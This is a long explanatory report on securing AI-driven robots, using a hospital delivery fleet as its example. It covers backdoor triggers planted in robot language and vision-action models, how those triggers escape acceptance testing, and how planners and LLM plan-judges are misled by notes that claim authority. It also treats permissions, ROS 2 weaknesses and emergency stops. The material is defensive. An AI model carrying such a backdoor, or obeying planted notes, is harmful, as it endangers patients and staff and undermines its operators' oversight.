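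Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the trigger. On six simulated tasks, the altered models did slightly better on average than the clean ones, although success rates on individual tasks rose or fell by large amounts. With GPT2-Large, success at petting a cat fell from 77% to 49%. A buyer with a clean copy might have investigated that drop, but most buyers don't have one. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. The triggers were two tokens long, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. Testing one pair a second would take about 80 years.

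Some triggers involve no words. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) used the robot's internal state, such as having completed a certain number of steps, and the attack worked in at least nine of ten trials for every combination of robot, model and map. With ten trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. *FlowHijack* (2026) used an upside-down cup as the trigger because the vision-language-action model it studied reacted strongly to pictures and hardly at all to added words. *TrapVLA* (2026) nevertheless designed hidden text triggers for this type of model by training directly on the intended change in movement, so a buyer can't safely rule out either visual or text triggers.

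The main defence is provenance, a record of who trained the model, on what data, and who has changed it since. For a planner like the one in *MuTRAP*, the record has to cover the small addition as well as the large model, because a hospital that checked only the large model would find it untouched. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but if the supplier unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will be valid and the trigger will still be there.

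### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Strangers' speech, signs, jailbreaks and planted triggers can all lead a planner to write a bad plan, so checking the plan could catch attacks that got past earlier defences. This check cannot protect a vision-language-action model that produces movements without writing a plan. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The system first filters out objects irrelevant to the plan. The judge then examines one action at a time, while the system tracks how each action would change the surroundings. Tracking these changes matters when the harm is spread over several steps. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is normal unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it.

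To test the system, the team took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, sometimes with five or more innocent steps in between. The table compares the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
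|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the more elaborate method produced more false alarms and caught almost no additional harmful plans. When given one action at a time, the judges flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, switching on a light twice or throwing out clean towels. The method did help three weaker judges. Two of them, Mixtral and Phi-4, had missed almost half of the harmful plans when given the whole plan at once. All the judges did worst on plans that made important items disappear, which is a concern for a hospital that uses robots to deliver medicines.

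Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half the plans in the test had been harmful, GPT-4o-mini's figures would mean that it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless plans when it saw them whole and 22% when it saw them one step at a time. At those rates, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would produce roughly 100 or 220 false alarms, and staff would soon start dismissing them. Hospital deliveries vary less than household chores, so the real rates could be lower, but the hospital should measure them on its own plans before letting the judge stop a robot.

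Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy. Samarakoon's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. In it, the same model checked its own plans in a separate request, which removed 85% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 90% of those on Gemini. Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved notes that claimed authority or appealed to safety, the same kind that had misled the planner. The second request included the same picture, so the checker was exposed to the same note.

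*PROTEA* avoids part of this problem. Its judge receives the plan and a description of the relevant objects but not the user's original words, so a trigger in the request wouldn't normally reach it. A misleading object name still could reach it, though, and if one supplier provided both models, they might contain the same hidden trigger. The harmful plans in the test were designed to be hard to spot, not to persuade the judge that they were safe.

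Using a different model as the judge, and keeping pictures and overheard speech away from it, would reduce the overlap. RoboGuard, an earlier system that Al Nahian and colleagues describe, has a trusted language model write safety rules for the robot's surroundings, then uses formal logic to test the plan against them. An attacker can't persuade a logical test to approve a plan, but the test is only as good as its rules. Altaweel and colleagues say that such rules take expert knowledge and rarely suit a new setting. This is a real difficulty for a general household robot, but a delivery robot has few actions and a fixed list of destinations, so a hospital could write most of its rules in an afternoon.

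Even a perfect harm detector would miss some unauthorised commands. If a stranger gets robot 12 to take a box to ward 5 instead of ward 4, every step of the new plan is safe, so there is no harm for *PROTEA* to detect. Comparing the plan with the nurse's order would catch the change.

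## Deciding who may command the robot: identities, permissions and updates

Comparing a plan with the nurse's order helps only if the robot can tell that the order came from her and that she had the right to give it. A designer can work towards this in six steps, in this sequence: list the command channels, remove the unnecessary ones, give every robot and person a separate identity, tie each robot to its owner, set permissions by role, and protect the software that enforces them. *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (2022) describes a similar method, in which engineers start by modelling the threats and repeat the process until they have secured every channel they need. They have to repeat it because a new app or update can add a channel.

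### Fewer channels

The list should come from testing the robot as well as from the maker's diagram. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* describes a search of the public internet for programs that use DDS, which its designers intended for local networks. The researchers expected to find a couple exposed by mistake but found several hundred, 35 of which kept sending replies indefinitely after a single message.

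A hospital technician can do something similar by connecting one robot to a test network and trying each radio and socket. The hospital then asks who uses each channel that responds and what would happen without that channel.

| Channel | What the hospital could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup | Keep it off until someone turns a key on the robot | A technician has to visit every robot when the Wi-Fi password changes |
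| Maker's support tunnel | Open it only for a session the hospital has requested | A stuck robot waits longer for help |
| Remote login for developers | Remove it | The hospital's engineers lose a repair tool |
| Sockets on the casing | Lock them behind a cover | Faults take longer to diagnose when Wi-Fi fails |

Visiting every robot in the example fleet takes just over four hours, at five minutes each. That is a modest amount of work if the password changes once a year, but if it changes every month, somebody will be tempted to leave the keys turned.

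### A separate identity for every robot and person

Each robot needs its own pair of keys. The private key stays in a protected chip, while anyone may know the public key. A certificate, signed by an authority that the hospital trusts, links the public key to a name such as "robot 12". To prove its identity, the robot signs a random number chosen by the other side. The other side then checks the signature with the public key. The number is different each time, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) describes such an exchange in DDS, where both programs contribute a random number before they agree on an encryption key.

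If each robot has its own key, a thief who extracts robot 12's key can impersonate only robot 12. UniPwn showed the danger of sharing one key among robots. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 also protected its configuration files with fixed keys.

People need separate identities too. If all the nurses on a ward share a login, the hospital can't withdraw one nurse's access without changing the login for everyone, and an investigator can't tell who sent a command. A badge reader on a shared ward phone can identify each nurse without the hospital having to give every nurse a phone, but someone has to be available to replace forgotten badges, including at night.

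Keys also get lost. If a robot's main board fails, its private key is usually lost too, and a technician has to register the repaired robot again. Losing the authority's private key is much worse because the hospital can no longer add robots or renew certificates. A backup prevents this but gives thieves another copy to steal. One reasonable compromise is to split the backup into two parts and have different managers keep them in separate safes.

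### Tying the robot to its owner

During setup, someone standing at the robot turns the physical key and loads the hospital's public key. From then on, the robot accepts new users, new settings or a new owner only if the hospital has signed the change. The maker's servers can hold a copy of this record, but the robot should rely on its own copy, because servers can get ownership wrong, as Unitree's did with the Go2.

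To sell a robot, the hospital signs a release, and the robot erases its maps, users and keys before accepting the buyer. But nobody can sign a release if the hospital has lost its key or gone out of business. The maker could keep the power to reassign robots, but then anyone who takes over its servers gets that power too. A reset switch inside the casing would also work, but a thief who opened the casing could use it. The switch suits a hospital better, since a thief would first have to get a heavy machine past the front desk. A small household robot is easier to steal, so relying on the maker for resets may be better.

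### Permissions for ordinary days and for emergencies

The hospital can enforce its division of authority when each permission names the commands, the robots and the limits. For example, a nurse on ward 4 may order, pause and cancel deliveries by robots 1 to 20 to destinations on an approved list. A technician may lower a speed limit without approval but needs a colleague's approval to raise it. The robot rejects any command that no permission covers.

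Surve and colleagues recommend applying such limits at every interface between two parts of a robot. Each interface should restrict who may communicate and what they may send, check that messages stay within safe bounds, and keep a record. The motion controller would then reject a command to drive at 3 metres a second, even if it came from the robot's own planner with a valid signature.

Strict permissions can hinder people when something unexpected happens. If robot 12 blocks a resuscitation team at night, nobody should need an account to move it. A lever that releases the brakes lets anyone push the robot aside without gaining access to its software. A sealed emergency card could also let its holder drive any robot slowly for ten minutes. Somebody will eventually misuse the card, so the robot should alert a supervisor as soon as the card is used.

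A robot that has to check every user's permissions with a server stops working when the network fails. Instead, the robot can carry a signed list of permissions with an expiry time. If the list lasts 24 hours, deliveries can continue through a day without a network, but a nurse who loses her job in the morning could command a disconnected robot until the next morning. If it lasts one hour, deliveries stop an hour into the failure. The hospital might allow 12 hours for deliveries and one hour for changes to settings, because a wrong delivery usually does less harm than a raised speed limit.

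### When the robot should obey

A robot should carry out a command only if it passes all five of these tests:

1. The signature is valid and covers the whole message, including the name of the robot.
2. The sender's role permits this command to this robot.
3. The message's counter is higher than the last one the robot accepted from this sender.
4. The message is recent, for example no more than 30 seconds old.
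5. The robot's present state allows the command.

In the example fleet, the nurse's app would number her requests to each robot and sign them. The server would add a route and sign that separately. Robot 12 could then verify that the order came from the nurse. An intruder on the server could still tamper with the route, but couldn't forge a request from her. The robot would also no longer depend on the maker's servers to check who owns it, the check that was missing for the Romo and Shark vacuums.

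Suppose a nurse sends robot 12 from the pharmacy to ward 4. Somebody records the order and sends it again 20 minutes later, when the robot is back on its charger. The nurse also sends an order to robot 31, which serves the operating theatres.

| Test | Genuine order | Recorded order, sent again | Genuine user, wrong robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role permits it | Yes | Yes | No |
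| Higher counter | Yes: 418 after 417 | No: 418 after 418 | Yes: her first order to robot 31 |
| Recent | Yes: 1 second old | No: 20 minutes old | Yes: 1 second old |
| State allows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Robot 12 sets off | Robot 12 refuses | Robot 31 refuses |

A recorded order still has a valid signature when an attacker resends it, because nobody has altered it. Encryption alone wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker doesn't need to read the message to resend it.

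The time limit is needed as well as the counter because an attacker could block order 419 in the afternoon and deliver it at three in the morning. If the nurse has sent robot 12 nothing since, 419 is still higher than the last number the robot accepted, so the robot can detect the delay only by checking the message's age. The counter is still needed to reject a copy that arrives within the 30 seconds.

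An attacker could also copy the nurse's order for robot 12 and send it to robot 13, which would reject it because the signed text names robot 12. If the nurse selects robot 13 by mistake and her role covers both robots, the order passes every check. The app can reduce such mistakes by showing where the robot is and what it is carrying before she confirms the order.

The robot should check a message's signature before storing its counter. Otherwise, a stranger could send a forged message numbered one billion, and the robot would refuse all the nurse's later orders as too old. The robot must also keep its counters through a restart.

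The time limit works only if the robot's clock agrees with the sender's. A robot's clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, so after roughly 17 days without a time signal, the robot would start refusing fresh orders. A robot that works offline for weeks could instead give the sender a random number to sign, which needs no clock but adds an exchange of messages to every order.

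### Protecting the software that makes the checks

An intruder who can replace the firmware can remove all five tests. Secure boot makes this harder by checking the software each time the robot starts. A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the maker's signature on a second program before running it. The second program checks the operating system, which checks the robot's other software. If a signature doesn't match, the robot stays still and shows an error.

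The checks have to cover the file of speed limits and the AI model, because changing either one changes how the robot behaves. Secure boot doesn't detect someone who breaks in while the robot is running, but the next restart will expose any change to the files it checks. Other machines can also use the result of these checks. *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026) mentions an extension of DDS in which a security chip certifies a computer's software, so programs on other computers can refuse to work with that computer if it has been altered.

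Updates need signatures too. The maker signs each one with a private key, preferably on a computer with no network connection, and the robot checks the signature before installing anything. An attacker who takes over the download server still can't create an update that the robot will accept.

However, an old version with a known flaw also has a genuine signature. If version 7 fixes a Bluetooth flaw, an attacker may try to reinstall version 6 to bring the flaw back. The robot can prevent this by storing a minimum version number in memory that only counts upwards, much as the order counter prevents old orders from working again.

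With this protection, the hospital can't return to version 6 if version 7 turns out to misjudge lift doors. It could try version 7 on two robots for a week before raising the minimum version on the whole fleet. The other 48 robots would still have the Bluetooth flaw during that week, so the trial should be much shorter if criminals are already exploiting it.

Secure boot can also stop the owner from repairing the robot. According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, most robot makers discourage independent repair in several ways, and Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots supply parts only to certified companies. The thesis argues for a right to repair and its account of the makers' motives is one-sided, but the conflict over repair is real. A maker can allow repairs by letting the owner install an additional signing key, using the switch inside the casing. The robot would then accept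 software signed with either key and show when it was running unofficial software. The hospital, or more likely a repair firm, would become responsible for the safety of that software.

An owner's key matters most if the maker closes, because only the owner could then sign an update to fix a newly found flaw. If the robots relied on one-year certificates issued by the maker's servers, the whole fleet would stop within 12 months of the closure. Before buying, a hospital should ask whether it can run the robots from its own server. It should also ask the maker to leave a third party with a final update that would let the robots accept the hospital's key if the maker went out of business.

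### What ROS 2 protects, and what it costs

ROS 2 can apply identities, permissions and encryption to the programs inside a robot. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that ROS 2 leaves out two other functions of the DDS security standard, logging and data labels, because some versions of DDS don't support them.

When security is on, each protected program has a certificate and a signed file that lists the topics it may publish to or read. Robot 12's camera program could publish pictures but not driving commands, so an intruder who controlled it could no longer override the planner's commands to wait. Encryption keeps other people on the hospital's Wi-Fi from reading the messages, and a check on each message shows whether it has been altered.

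According to the official ROS 2 documentation, even a complete set of security files has no effect until someone turns security on. Once it is on, the permissive setting still lets programs start unprotected if their files are missing, while the stricter setting blocks them. Under the permissive setting, people will probably notice a mistake in one program, because protected programs don't exchange messages with unprotected ones and the robot may not drive. But if the files are missing for the whole robot, all its programs start unprotected and communicate normally, so the robot still delivers the lunches and nobody on the ward would notice anything wrong.

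According to the documentation, one certificate often serves as the authority for both identities and permissions. This saves work, but anyone who steals its private key can create a new identity and grant it any permission.

A buyer may now encounter middleware other than DDS. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*, report that an alternative called Zenoh gained the highest level of official support in 2025. ROS 2's *Setting up security* includes a step that creates security files for Zenoh's router, but a buyer should still ask which middleware the robot uses and test whether it rejects an unknown program.

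Protection slows messages down. In a test of a million messages described in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, DDS security raised the average delay to 1.55 times the unprotected level. A VPN, an encrypted tunnel between computers, raised it to 3.06 times, and the two together raised it to 4.19 times. Assuming an unprotected message takes one millisecond, DDS security adds about half a millisecond, in which a robot of the example fleet moves less than a millimetre. Using both would add about 3.2 milliseconds, in which the robot would move about 5 millimetres. A legged robot that corrects its balance 500 times a second has much less time to spare, because it has only 2 milliseconds for each correction.

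Kim and colleagues found that a VPN added less delay than ROS 2's own security, which almost doubled the delay in some of their tests. They used an early release of ROS 2 on virtual machines, so the ranking probably depends on software and setup. A maker should measure the delay on its own robot.

*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security hampers short messages more than long ones because encryption and checking add a fixed overhead to each message. When messages were sent in batches on a wired network, almost as much data could be transferred with security as without it. Batching suits stored readings better than driving commands, which are short and shouldn't wait for a batch to fill.

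For the example fleet, delay is a poor reason to leave security off, but the administrative work is a better one. If each robot runs 20 separately protected programs, the hospital has 1,000 certificates to manage. Fazzari's design includes a tool that drafts permissions by observing a running system, but someone has to review the draft because it may include access that a program used only because of a mistake and omit access that it needs once a year.

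### Weaknesses that remain with ROS 2's security on

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a formal model of ROS 2's communication and used software to search it for violations of its security rules. They found four weaknesses, all useful to an attacker who already controls one robot in the fleet.

The most serious weaknesses concern permissions that the owner has withdrawn. When the owner issues a new permissions file, the old one's signature remains valid, so a compromised robot can load the old file again. Like a recorded order or an outdated firmware version, the file is genuine but no longer current. New permissions also take effect only when a program restarts, so a compromised robot can keep the old ones by not restarting the program. The other two weaknesses expose information, such as which programs communicate with each other.

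In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot still had access to doors in areas it had left, and it closed those doors on other robots. The researchers also tested three real robots in a model warehouse. False position reports sent in one robot's name made it crash into walls and other robots. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped working instead, because the commands it received contradicted what its sensors detected.

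The team's website, *secure sros2*, says that ROS 2's development version incorporated the suggested remedy, certificate revocation, in July 2022. The paper says only that the developers documented how to revoke certificates by hand, and that no complete automatic solution existed yet.

Three years later, *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) still described only two ways to cancel a stolen identity. The owner can wait for it to expire, or replace the security files on every robot and restart the programs. At ten minutes a robot, the second option would take one technician more than eight hours for the example fleet. Certificates that last a week instead of a year would shorten the wait, but a technician would have to visit any robot stored for longer than a week before it could work again.

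Xia and colleagues also found that a program can impersonate another program if it obtains the right files. Running each program under its own operating-system account makes those files harder to steal. This matters because robots commonly run software from several developers. Of the 54 open-source projects the team examined, 45 used outside packages.

Even with security on, a program can't tell which of several permitted senders published a message. A designer can give the planner and a remote operator separate topics for driving commands and have one small program decide which to follow.

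Some published weaknesses may not exist. Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* describes a flaw in ROS 2's permissions that would let attackers run their own code, but notes that several third parties dispute it for lack of evidence.

### Starting a robot from a distance

A robot that starts on a valid remote order can still injure a cleaner who has her hand beside its wheels, because the person who sent the order can't see her. Makers should therefore deliver robots with remote start disabled, and someone beside the robot should confirm that it is safe to move.

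This rule would defeat the purpose of a delivery fleet if it applied to every order, because each order activates a robot waiting on its charger. A porter could instead inspect each robot at the start of a shift and turn a key that releases it for 12 hours. During that time, a valid order may start the robot after a flashing light and a three-second warning tone. A robot that someone has switched off, repaired or stopped in an emergency needs a new inspection.

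Releasing all 50 robots takes about 17 minutes a shift, at 20 seconds each. If the hospital releases only ten robots for the night and robot 12 isn't one of them, even someone with a stolen login can't send it to an empty ward. The key should cut the power to the wheel motors, because a compromised computer could ignore a switch that only sends it a signal. However, remote support staff can't restart a stopped robot at night, so it stays where it is until someone on site reaches it.

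Only one person should be able to drive a robot at a time, which is not the case on the Vision 60. The robot can enforce this by granting control for half a second at a time, with the operator's device renewing it automatically. If the renewals stop, the robot halts, and somebody else may ask for control. At full speed, a robot in the example fleet would travel 75 centimetres before it began to brake. A two-second limit would cause fewer unnecessary halts where the Wi-Fi is weak, but the robot would travel 3 metres before braking. A person standing at the robot should be able to take control from a distant operator, but not the other way round.

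The robot should also show who is in control, with a message such as "following a delivery order", "driven by hospital staff" or "driven by remote support". Naming the role instead of the person protects the support worker's privacy. The porter who saw robot 12 that night could have read the message and phoned the support firm. An intruder with root access could make an ordinary screen display anything, so the maker could add a lamp, controlled by its own small processor, that lights up whenever driving commands arrive from outside. The lamp makes each robot slightly more expensive and helps only if the staff know what it means.

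## Stopping a robot whose computer cannot be trusted

If the lamp on robot 12 shows that an outsider is driving it, and it is heading towards a patient, a porter has to stop it without waiting to find out who is responsible. The robot may have a stop button on its casing, another in the app and perhaps a radio remote. Some of these work only if the robot's main computer passes the command on, and an intruder with root access controls that computer.

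### What the button is connected to

When a nurse presses "stop" in the app, the message travels through the maker's servers and the robot's main computer to the motion controller. A compromised computer can discard the message, delay it for several seconds, or show "stopped" on the screen while the wheels keep turning. A red button on the casing has the same weakness if it is wired to the same computer.

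In an independent safety circuit, the motors get their power through contactors, heavy-duty switches that a small current holds closed against a spring. That current runs through the stop button. Pressing the button interrupts the current, the springs open the contactors, and the motors lose power whatever the computer commands. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it stops the robot instead of disabling the button. Designers usually put two contactors in series, in case the contacts of one weld together.

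*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Siemens, the researchers' employer. In it, a button, a safety controller and two contactors together have 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. At that rate, 50 robots running day and night would have about one such failure every 300 years. The calculation covers worn and faulty parts but not sabotage, so the figure is of very little use if an intruder can reprogram the safety controller over the hospital's network.

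Husarion, which makes a wheeled robot called Panther, avoids this by putting its emergency unit's settings on switches inside the robot. An intruder on the network can't reach them, but a technician can still set one wrongly. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* therefore tells owners to trigger the stop themselves and check that it works as expected.

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has a software stop. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes controllers that must keep checking in with the robot, which cuts motor power if one misses its deadline. An intruder therefore can't keep the robot running just by blocking messages. But the owner chooses the deadline, and the documented maximum is 65,530 seconds, about 18 hours, for the only type of controller whose messages the firmware verifies. Since version 3.3, Spot can also run without this service.

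### Cutting power, slowing down or holding still

Engineers distinguish between cutting power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power, and stopping it but leaving the power on. The safest option depends on what the robot does without power.

| Robot | Immediate power removal | Controlled stop, then power off | Held posture with power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | Safe on a level floor if the brakes clamp without power; otherwise it rolls on | Gentler on the load, but needs a working controller | Useful on a slope if there are no brakes |
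| Arm | Brakes hold the joints, but the gripper may drop its load | Avoids a jerk, but needs a working controller | Keeps hold of the load while the controller works |
| Two-legged | Falls | Can sit or crouch first if it keeps its balance | Stands until its power or balancing software fails |

A robot with a wheeled base and two arms can combine these methods. The one described in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) had a wireless software stop that held the arms still and cut power to the base, so that a person could push the robot away. A separate button on the robot cut battery power to everything, including the control computer, so only that button is reliable if the computer is compromised.

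Legged robots are harder to stop safely. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops when its motors suddenly lose power, and recommends letting it sit down first. Cutting power to a walking humanoid causes an uncontrolled fall. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a fixed or naturally stable machine, and ISO lists its standard for self-balancing industrial robots as a committee draft.

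The Siemens team built a work cell for a Unitree G1 in which a safety controller sends the stop command by radio and the robot's own balancing program brings the robot to a standstill. The team interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped upright within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as one in five. Stopping takes longer if one foot is in the air, because the robot has to finish the step. Braking too hard can also make the robot fall.

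Faster movements are harder to stop. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping program for the G1 that succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 simulated attempts, though its success rate clearly dropped at starting speeds of 2 to 3 metres a second. On a real G1, 28 of 30 stops failed during the hardest of five motions. The team hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so it inferred these failures from the program's own estimates.

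The program also estimates whether an upright stop is still possible. If not, it switches the joints to damping, in which they resist movement without holding a position. In one simulated test, it wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. It also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded, which could make a robot go down unnecessarily.

A robot that stays upright while stopping can still hit something with its arms on the way to the stopping posture. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations of a G1 moving objects, a stop would have been unsafe at almost three in ten of the sampled moments, typically because of the arms. The researchers trained a monitor to recognise such moments and argue that its accuracy of over 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level.

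That claim is too strong. The figure comes from simulation, at a setting that also misjudged 38% of the safe moments. On the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the monitor, later wrote that a monitor of this kind doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

All three studies deal with accidents. A stopping program cannot stop a robot if an intruder has deleted it, and the G1 in the Siemens cell receives its stop commands on its ordinary onboard computer. A maker could instead run the program on a separate processor with its own connection to the motors. The program from Long and colleagues may suit this setup because it uses only the robot's tilt, rotation, joint readings and previous command, and needs no camera, map or network. The separate processor would also have to run the walking program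 that the stopping program steers.

### How far the robot travels after someone presses stop

The robot first covers some distance before braking begins, and then some more while it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At full speed, a robot of the example fleet that brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels about 0.56 metres while braking. A delay of 0.3 seconds before braking adds 0.45 metres, for a total of about 1.0 metre. With a delay of 1 second, the total is about 2.1 metres.

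| Speed | 0.3-second delay | 1-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 m | 0.56 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 1.25 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.06 m |
| 3.0 m/s, if an intruder has removed the limit | 3.15 m | 5.25 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking part of the stopping distance, so raising the speed limit is dangerous. The figures are realistic for a robot of this kind. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged RBQ to assume it needs up to about 1 metre to stop on flat ground and more on slopes.

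These distances also assume that the brakes work without power. If robot 12 had no brakes and rolling friction slowed it by 0.2 metres per second squared, it would coast for more than 5 metres after a power cut. It could speed up if it were going down a wheelchair ramp.

A separate timer limits how long a compromised computer can delay the stop. The safety circuit signals the computer to brake, starts the timer, and opens the contactors when the time runs out. Normal braking from full speed takes 0.75 seconds, so a 1-second timer lets a robot with a working computer stop gently. A compromised computer can keep the robot driving for that second, and the robot then needs another 0.56 metres to stop, for a total of 2.1 metres. A 0.3-second timer cuts this to 1.0 metre, but the brakes would clamp halfway through every normal stop and might throw the medicine to the floor.

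A person may also be walking towards the robot, and a safety standard that Ding and colleagues use assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, robot 12 takes 1.05 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it covers another 1.7 metres in that time, so the two have to be at least 2.7 metres apart when someone presses the button.

The same standard sets how far a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects someone crossing it, must be from the danger. For the Siemens cell, the team estimates a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, which requires a distance of 1.8 metres before any allowance for reaching through the beams. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The estimate includes 39 milliseconds for the radio link, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. A delay that long would raise the response time to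 almost 1.3 seconds.

### Who should be able to stop the robot

In an emergency, nobody should have to log in before stopping a robot. But if anyone can send a stop command over a network, outsiders can stop the robot too. The flaw that INCIBE lists as CVE-2026-12989 let anyone on the Vision 60's Wi-Fi network stop it this way.

Halting a robot can do harm, for example by leaving a patient without medicine. If one message halts the whole example fleet and each robot needs a three-minute inspection before it restarts, a porter will need two and a half hours to get them all running again. The outsider can then send the message again immediately.

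Anyone can be allowed to use the stop button on the casing, because a person has to be beside the robot to press it and can stop only that robot. A stop command sent from a distance needs authentication, but an expired certificate or a forgotten password could then block a genuine stop. In a safer design, as with remote driving, the robot moves only while an authorised controller keeps sending signed permission. An expired certificate would then halt the robot.

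Spot's check-ins work in a similar way, but each controller must reply with the result of a simple calculation on a number from the robot. Anyone can do this calculation, so the reply shows that the link is live but not who is at the other end. The robot has to check the controller's identity separately. It should also protect the list of permitted controllers as carefully as the stop itself, because replacing the list on Spot has the same effect as cutting the power.

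Signatures do not prevent someone from jamming the radio link, which can halt every robot that depends on it. The hospital can only choose how long the robots wait before they stop. Most hospitals should probably choose a short wait and accept some nuisance stops, because a wheeled robot that halts by mistake usually does less harm than one that nobody can stop.

### How a safety filter works, and what it assumes

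Stopping a robot is drastic when it has only planned to pass too close to someone. A safety filter corrects the movement instead. Several times a second, it takes the planned movement from the planner or controller and looks for the closest one that satisfies the safety constraints. If the planner outputs a speed of 1.5 metres a second and the fastest safe speed is 0.8, the filter sets the speed to 0.8.

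Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, give the general rule, which in simplified form is:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to φ̇ ≤ −D and u ∈ U

Here, u_ref is the planned movement and u is the movement the filter computes. The first part measures how much they differ. U contains all the movements the motors can produce. The safety index φ depends on the robot's distance from an obstacle, and often on its speed, and is positive when the robot is too close. Its rate of change is φ̇, and D is the rate at which the filter requires φ to fall. A higher D makes the correction more forceful.

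The filter guarantees only that the movement satisfies this rule, and only if such a movement exists. To prevent a collision, it also needs suitable settings, an accurate model of how the robot moves, and the true positions of the robot and the obstacles. The filter software must be unaltered, and every command must pass through it. An intruder with root access can send commands to the motors by another route.

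Even an intact filter can fail if its settings don't suit the situation. Suppose robot 12 is driving at full speed with an obstacle 1 metre ahead. Ignoring delays, it must brake at 1.125 metres per second squared or more to stop in time, and its maximum is 2. With the filter set to require only 1, the robot could follow the rule all the way and still hit the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. With the filter set to require 2.5, no movement the robot can make would satisfy the rule. Any setting between 1.125 and 2 works, but if the obstacle appears half a metre ahead, the robot would need to brake at 2.25, so no setting would stop it in time.

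### When two acceptable tasks lead to a collision

Bao and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could exploit these failures. For example, one user might ask a humanoid to move its hand from one place to another, which it can do safely. A second user then asks it to reach for something else first, which it can also do safely. When the robot resumes the original task, its arm is in a different position or moving at a different speed, and the filter can no longer prevent a collision. Both users are authorised to give their commands, so identity and permission checks would not stop them.

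The team tested seven filters.

| Filter | When it intervenes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | At or beyond the safety limit | The safety index falls at a fixed rate |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | At or beyond the limit | The index falls faster the further the robot is over the limit |
| Control Barrier Function (CBF) | All the time | The robot also approaches the limit slowly enough |
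| Relaxed versions: R-SSA, R-SSS and R-CBF | R-SSA and R-SSS beyond the limit, R-CBF all the time | The same, but the filter may fall short of the requirement at a penalty |
| Projected SSA (p-SSA) | At or beyond the limit | The smallest possible shortfall first, then the movement closest to the plan |

In simulations with a single obstacle, the team found at least one harmful combination of tasks for every filter. SSA's correction was too weak for the arm's speed. A stronger setting prevented the collision, but an even stronger one brought the failure back, because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle couldn't move away as fast as the filter required. The relaxed and projected filters always find some movement, but only by lowering safety below the level they were set to provide.

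All seven look only one step ahead, so a movement that is safe now can leave the robot in a position from which it cannot move safely.

The paper's figures for its automated search tool, SIREN, are inconsistent. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as a baseline that picked the extra tasks at random. In the results, SIREN found 3,277 attacks and the baseline found 1,760, a ratio of 1.86, which is also the figure in the introduction. Nothing in the results supports "three times". The text also mentions 35 simulated scenarios, but the results table has 40. The reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% fit 40 scenarios with 125 trials each, so 40 is probably the correct number for this comparison.

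In these scenarios, about a third of the randomly chosen extra tasks caused a failure. This baseline result may matter more to a hospital than the gain over it, because ordinary users could cause the same failures by accident. A collision after two unusual requests is therefore not proof of an attack. But the team chose the scenarios because they were vulnerable, and says it doesn't know how common such situations are.

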